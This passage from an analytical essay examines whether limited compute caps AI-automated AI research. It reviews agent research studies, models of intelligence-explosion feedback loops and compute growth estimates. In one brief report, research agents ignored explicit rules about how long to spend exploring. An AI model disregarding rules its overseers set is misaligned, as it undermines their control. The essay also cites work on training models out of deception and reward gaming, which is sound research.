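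Two other tests of open-ended research had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a study in which agents got the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors firmly rejected both of the resulting papers. They found that the agents misjudged what was worth publishing and responded unimaginatively when a research design had flaws. The team's essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), adds that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring.

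The other test, Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, includes newer models. Agents had 12 hours on H100s for each of 25 research problems and had to devise their own ways of measuring progress. None of the five models reached the high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average score of 0.523.

### Choosing which ideas to test

Agents have done much better where the goal is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each method using about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared all their results. A method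 counted only if it left the model's general abilities intact.

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for giving in to users) and 96 per cent (for gaming a reward) of the gap to a perfect score. They also beat the untrained models on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked in models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat theirs, and the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost at most $960 for a full run, excluding the GPUs, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

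The agents could have done better without having better research taste, because they had more attempts and more feedback. They tested 166 methods per problem on average, learning from each result, while the researchers submitted about four ideas per problem and couldn't revise them. In the normal model from the previous section, the best of 166 ideas beats the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations even if both groups' ideas are equally good. Chen and colleagues call the result evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks and agents search for methods. The agents could succeed with modest taste because each test cost about a dollar of GPU time. A laboratory can't test 166 ideas per problem when each one needs a near-frontier experiment.

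Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement more directly with *TASTE*. A model reads two proposals for safety research and picks the better one, and the test checks its choices against experts' labels on 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

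Even 60 per cent would be useful if it were real. If scores follow a normal distribution and the pairs are random, the share of pairs ranked correctly is:

share correct = ½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

By this formula, 60 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, and 77 per cent to about 0.75. In the earlier example of 1,000 designs and a fixed testing budget, guesses with a correlation of 0.3 raised the laboratory's gain from 1.8 to about 2.4. But with only 92 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 60 per cent is about ten points either way, so the model may have done no better than chance. The labels are also experts' opinions, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which work.

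### Wider exploration or more tuning?

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is the most direct test of whether agents can move beyond known designs. Agents running on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 spent two weeks in the spring on the optimiser track. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours, worth $28,000 at $2 an hour. When they could build on other people's submissions, they set new records, and Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human result. In one part of the project, where every idea first had to pass a novelty check, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

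The agents may have rejected some good new ideas because of bad settings, since they didn't always adjust the learning rate to suit a new optimiser. The people running the project doubted several of these rejections. By August, stronger models were much better at testing, and cutting them off from the internet made them slightly more creative. They still produced no fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the cause was the models or the narrowness of the task.

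AI's record in mathematics makes it less likely that the cause is a general lack of originality. METR notes that in 2026 OpenAI's Astra answered half of one problem on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems by constructing a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object that mathematicians had not known to exist. But a proof is either right or wrong and takes little compute to check, whereas a new architecture is tested in a small model, where its score is noisy and may not hold in a larger one. An agent trying to raise its score quickly is therefore more likely to succeed by adjusting a known design than by trying an unusual one that needs weeks of tuning before it works.

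People also limited what most of these agents could try. The architecture searches all stayed within linear attention or its close relatives, and Prime Intellect's agents could not change the architecture. So far, cheap labour has mainly produced many more tests of ideas close to known ones. Such tests can still be very valuable, since imported and adapted ideas account for about 20-fold of the 31-fold speed-up on NanoGPT. But somebody had to invent those ideas first, and people invented Muon, the speedrun's most influential contribution.

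## Does compute bind harder as labour keeps growing?

In most of the earlier calculations, a laboratory's labour jumped once and its compute stayed fixed. But agents keep getting better and cheaper, so research labour will probably grow for years, and compute will grow too. The table assumes that labour grows tenfold a year and compute grows 2.5-fold, which is close to its current rate. It uses the same CES function as before, with a labour weight of 0.55, and doesn't yet allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

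| Year | Labour | Compute | Pace of algorithmic progress, σ = 1 | Pace, σ = 0.67 | Gain from 1 per cent more labour, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 per cent |
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.38 per cent |
| 2 | 100 | 6.3 | 29 | 18 | 0.23 per cent |
| 3 | 1,000 | 16 | 154 | 58 | 0.13 per cent |

At σ = 1, compute never binds harder, and the pace of research rises 5.4-fold every year. At σ = 0.67, the pace rises 4.8-fold in the first year but only 3.2-fold in the third, and its growth eventually slows to 2.5-fold a year, the same as compute's. In this case, adding chips keeps raising the laboratory's maximum pace, but extra labour speeds up research less and less.

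### What tightens the limit and what loosens it

One force that tightens the limit is that ideas get harder to find. In Jones's growth model, algorithmic efficiency A grows at this rate:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, λ allows for duplicated work as before, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. The eleventh doubling takes 5.7 times as long as the first.

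Frontier models are also growing, so experiments at their scale need more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a laboratory's experiment compute grows fourfold a year and its largest training run grows fivefold, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run falls by 20 per cent a year, to about half after three years.

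AI workers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

This competition for chips should ease if compute becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory uses half its research chips for agents and half for experiments, and better software then makes the agents 100 times as efficient. The best split is still half and half if σ = 1, but it moves to 18 per cent for agents and 82 per cent for experiments if σ = 0.67, because the laboratory now has far more labour than it can use.

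More efficient algorithms ease the compute limit by reducing how much compute AI workers and many experiments need. Better models also bring in money for more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company then agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity.

AI also already helps to design better chips, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). But new chips usually take years to manufacture and install in data centres, while a laboratory can use a better model for research almost immediately.

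### When progress sustains itself

Whether the forces that loosen the compute constraint outweigh those that tighten it depends partly on whether AI progress can speed up further progress. Cunningham and colleagues start with Jones's model and hold the number of researchers fixed. Better algorithms may make further improvements easier or harder to find. If 1 per cent more efficiency makes improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, the growth rate keeps rising even without more researchers. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the corresponding figure is well below 1 per cent, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

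AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and those models do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress then sustains itself if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last term at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

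With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles for the next doubling to come as quickly. If each point adds 9 per cent to research effort, 4.5 points add 47 per cent, so the next doubling takes longer. If each point adds 20 per cent, research effort rises 2.3-fold, so the next doubling comes sooner. The strength of the loop is 0.56 in the first case and 1.19 in the second.

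Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point a model gains raises uplift by nine per cent. They get this figure by attributing the whole fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey to the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, but think the effect of each point is probably rising.

This conclusion is fragile. The fourfold figure probably describes labour alone. If so, with a labour exponent of 0.55, it implies only about 5 per cent more research effort per point. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when one counts improvements at every stage of development. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would exceed.

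Even a feedback loop above 1 can weaken. If AI speeds up only one of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, total efficiency can at most double, however much that step improves.

Scarce experiment compute weakens the loop in a similar way. The condition keeps the same form, but each extra point of capability adds less research effort as labour outgrows compute. Suppose the loop's strength starts at 1.19, capability helps only by adding labour, and experiment compute is fixed. At σ = 0.67, the strength falls to 1 by the time labour has doubled, and progress starts to slow. At σ ≈ 0.87 (ρ = −0.15, the AI Futures Project's median), labour can grow tenfold before this happens. At σ = 1, the loop never weakens. These figures assume that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. If they did, the loop would last longer.

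If better AI also pays for more chips, a weak core loop may be enough. In the case with a strength of 0.56, suppose each point of capability lets the company buy 5 per cent more compute, and compute has an exponent of 0.45 in research. Extra training compute then adds about 0.32 and extra research compute about 0.14, which brings the total to 1.02, just above the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to run more slowly than the loop through algorithms. They also note that AI companies are spending mainly investors' money, so the companies' budgets depend on expectations as well as on revenue from their models.

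### Cheaper AI workers and more capable ones

A single measure of capability hides an important difference, which Tadepalli examines in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. Research needs all the tasks, and he assumes an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.61. His formula gives these levels of research output, as multiples of what the human staff could do alone:

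| Labour that the chips can supply | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the staff | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times as much | 4.3 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

Sustained acceleration requires AI workers' efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the other tasks and become the bottleneck, while if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. In the first row, raising the share of tasks AI can do from half to 90 per cent adds nothing.

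Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, each of which has to be above 1. The estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). He measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do until then.

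Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. He says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations cover only the range of published estimates. His firmer finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations.

METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that there are also limits to what more AI labour can achieve. An agent's improvements levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on people kept producing gains.

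Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. If research also needs experiments, their number would have to grow fast enough too, and acceleration would occur in fewer than 49 per cent of the simulations.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought do include experiment compute and hold it fixed. They start from the day when AI has fully automated AI research, with each researcher replaced by 30 AI workers who are just as able and think 30 times as fast. They estimate a roughly 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone then compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20 per cent chance that they compress more than ten. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so three years of AI progress without new chips requires six years of software progress at the recent rate.

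The forecast depends mainly on the initial speed-up in software progress and on the returns to further research, r. Their median estimate for the initial speed-up is eightfold. As in the other models, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that returns fall as software approaches its physical limits.

Fixed compute cuts their estimate of r by more than half, from about 4 to 1.7. The starting figure is based on research into computer vision, with allowances added for more capable models and for improvements after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because the number of experiments would no longer grow, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy ideas that work only on ever larger hardware. A final cut, to 1.2, accounts for ideas getting harder to find before full automation.

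In their model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Here p is their measure of the returns to adding workers in parallel, and its median is 0.3. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so after an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. The first ten doublings take about 70 days if r stays at 2.4, which makes each one shorter than the last, and about 230 days if r stays at 0.6, which makes each one longer. At the recent rate, ten doublings would take two and a half years. Because of the initial speed-up, a lot of progress can fit into a year even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

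That jump depends heavily on σ, which Davidson and Houlden set at 1. Their simple model then predicts a 15-fold jump, and they chose a median of eight partly to be cautious. If σ were about 0.7 (ρ = −0.4), as in manufacturing, the same increase in labour would make software progress only 4.3 times as fast, and no amount of labour could make it more than 5.7 times as fast. Six years of software progress in one year would then be impossible unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need. Their range for the jump starts at twofold, which allows for some cases like this, but the 60 per cent estimate still depends on compute usually being a fairly weak bottleneck.

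### Could fixed compute stop the process?

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate how quickly AI research could accelerate, ignoring limits on compute and data. They average published estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If AI does all the research and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

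A sceptic can argue that those limits would stop the process. As noted earlier, if a company with a fixed stock of chips uses every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run doesn't grow. If labour can't replace those experiments, a million more AI workers wouldn't speed up progress. Ideas would still get harder to find, so each improvement would take longer than the last.

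Past progress can't easily refute this, because compute was growing the whole time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that growing compute probably makes their estimates of r too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. The error could easily be large enough to matter. If half the effect they attribute to researchers came from growing compute, λ would be 0.70 instead of 1.40. Each doubling would then take 24 per cent longer than the one before, instead of 24 per cent less time.

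Training time is another obstacle, since a frontier run can take three months or more. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that more efficient algorithms can shorten both training runs and experiments. A company that uses efficiency gains this way has less left for making its AI more capable. But when Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their forecasting model, their forecasts hardly changed.

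The assumption that tests must always grow with the frontier may also be wrong. Better forecasts from small runs would make large tests less necessary, and some improvements need no large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

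None of these replies shows that progress would accelerate, but they do make a complete halt unlikely. A halt would require both that labour cannot replace near-frontier experiments and that no useful research can avoid them. The main evidence for the first condition is Whitfill and Wu's problematic near-frontier estimate of σ. The many discoveries made on small models over the past decade are evidence against the second. A gradual slowdown is much more plausible, because it only requires σ to be somewhat below 1 or past returns to have depended on growing compute.

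### How fast is compute growing?

The supply of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 it expected similar growth this year. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported slightly slower growth in computing capacity, 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

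Capacity for running agents grew much faster, 4.6-fold in a year, because it also depends on memory and on communication between chips. If software also makes AI workers 2.5 times as efficient each year, as in Tadepalli's baseline, the AI labour that the world's chips can supply grows more than elevenfold a year. That is close to the tenfold growth in the first table, with compute growing about a quarter as fast.

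The leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20 per cent share quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five.

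After that, the laboratories' compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the laboratories' compute would start to grow more slowly just when they had far more labour than they have today, after several years of cheaper AI workers.
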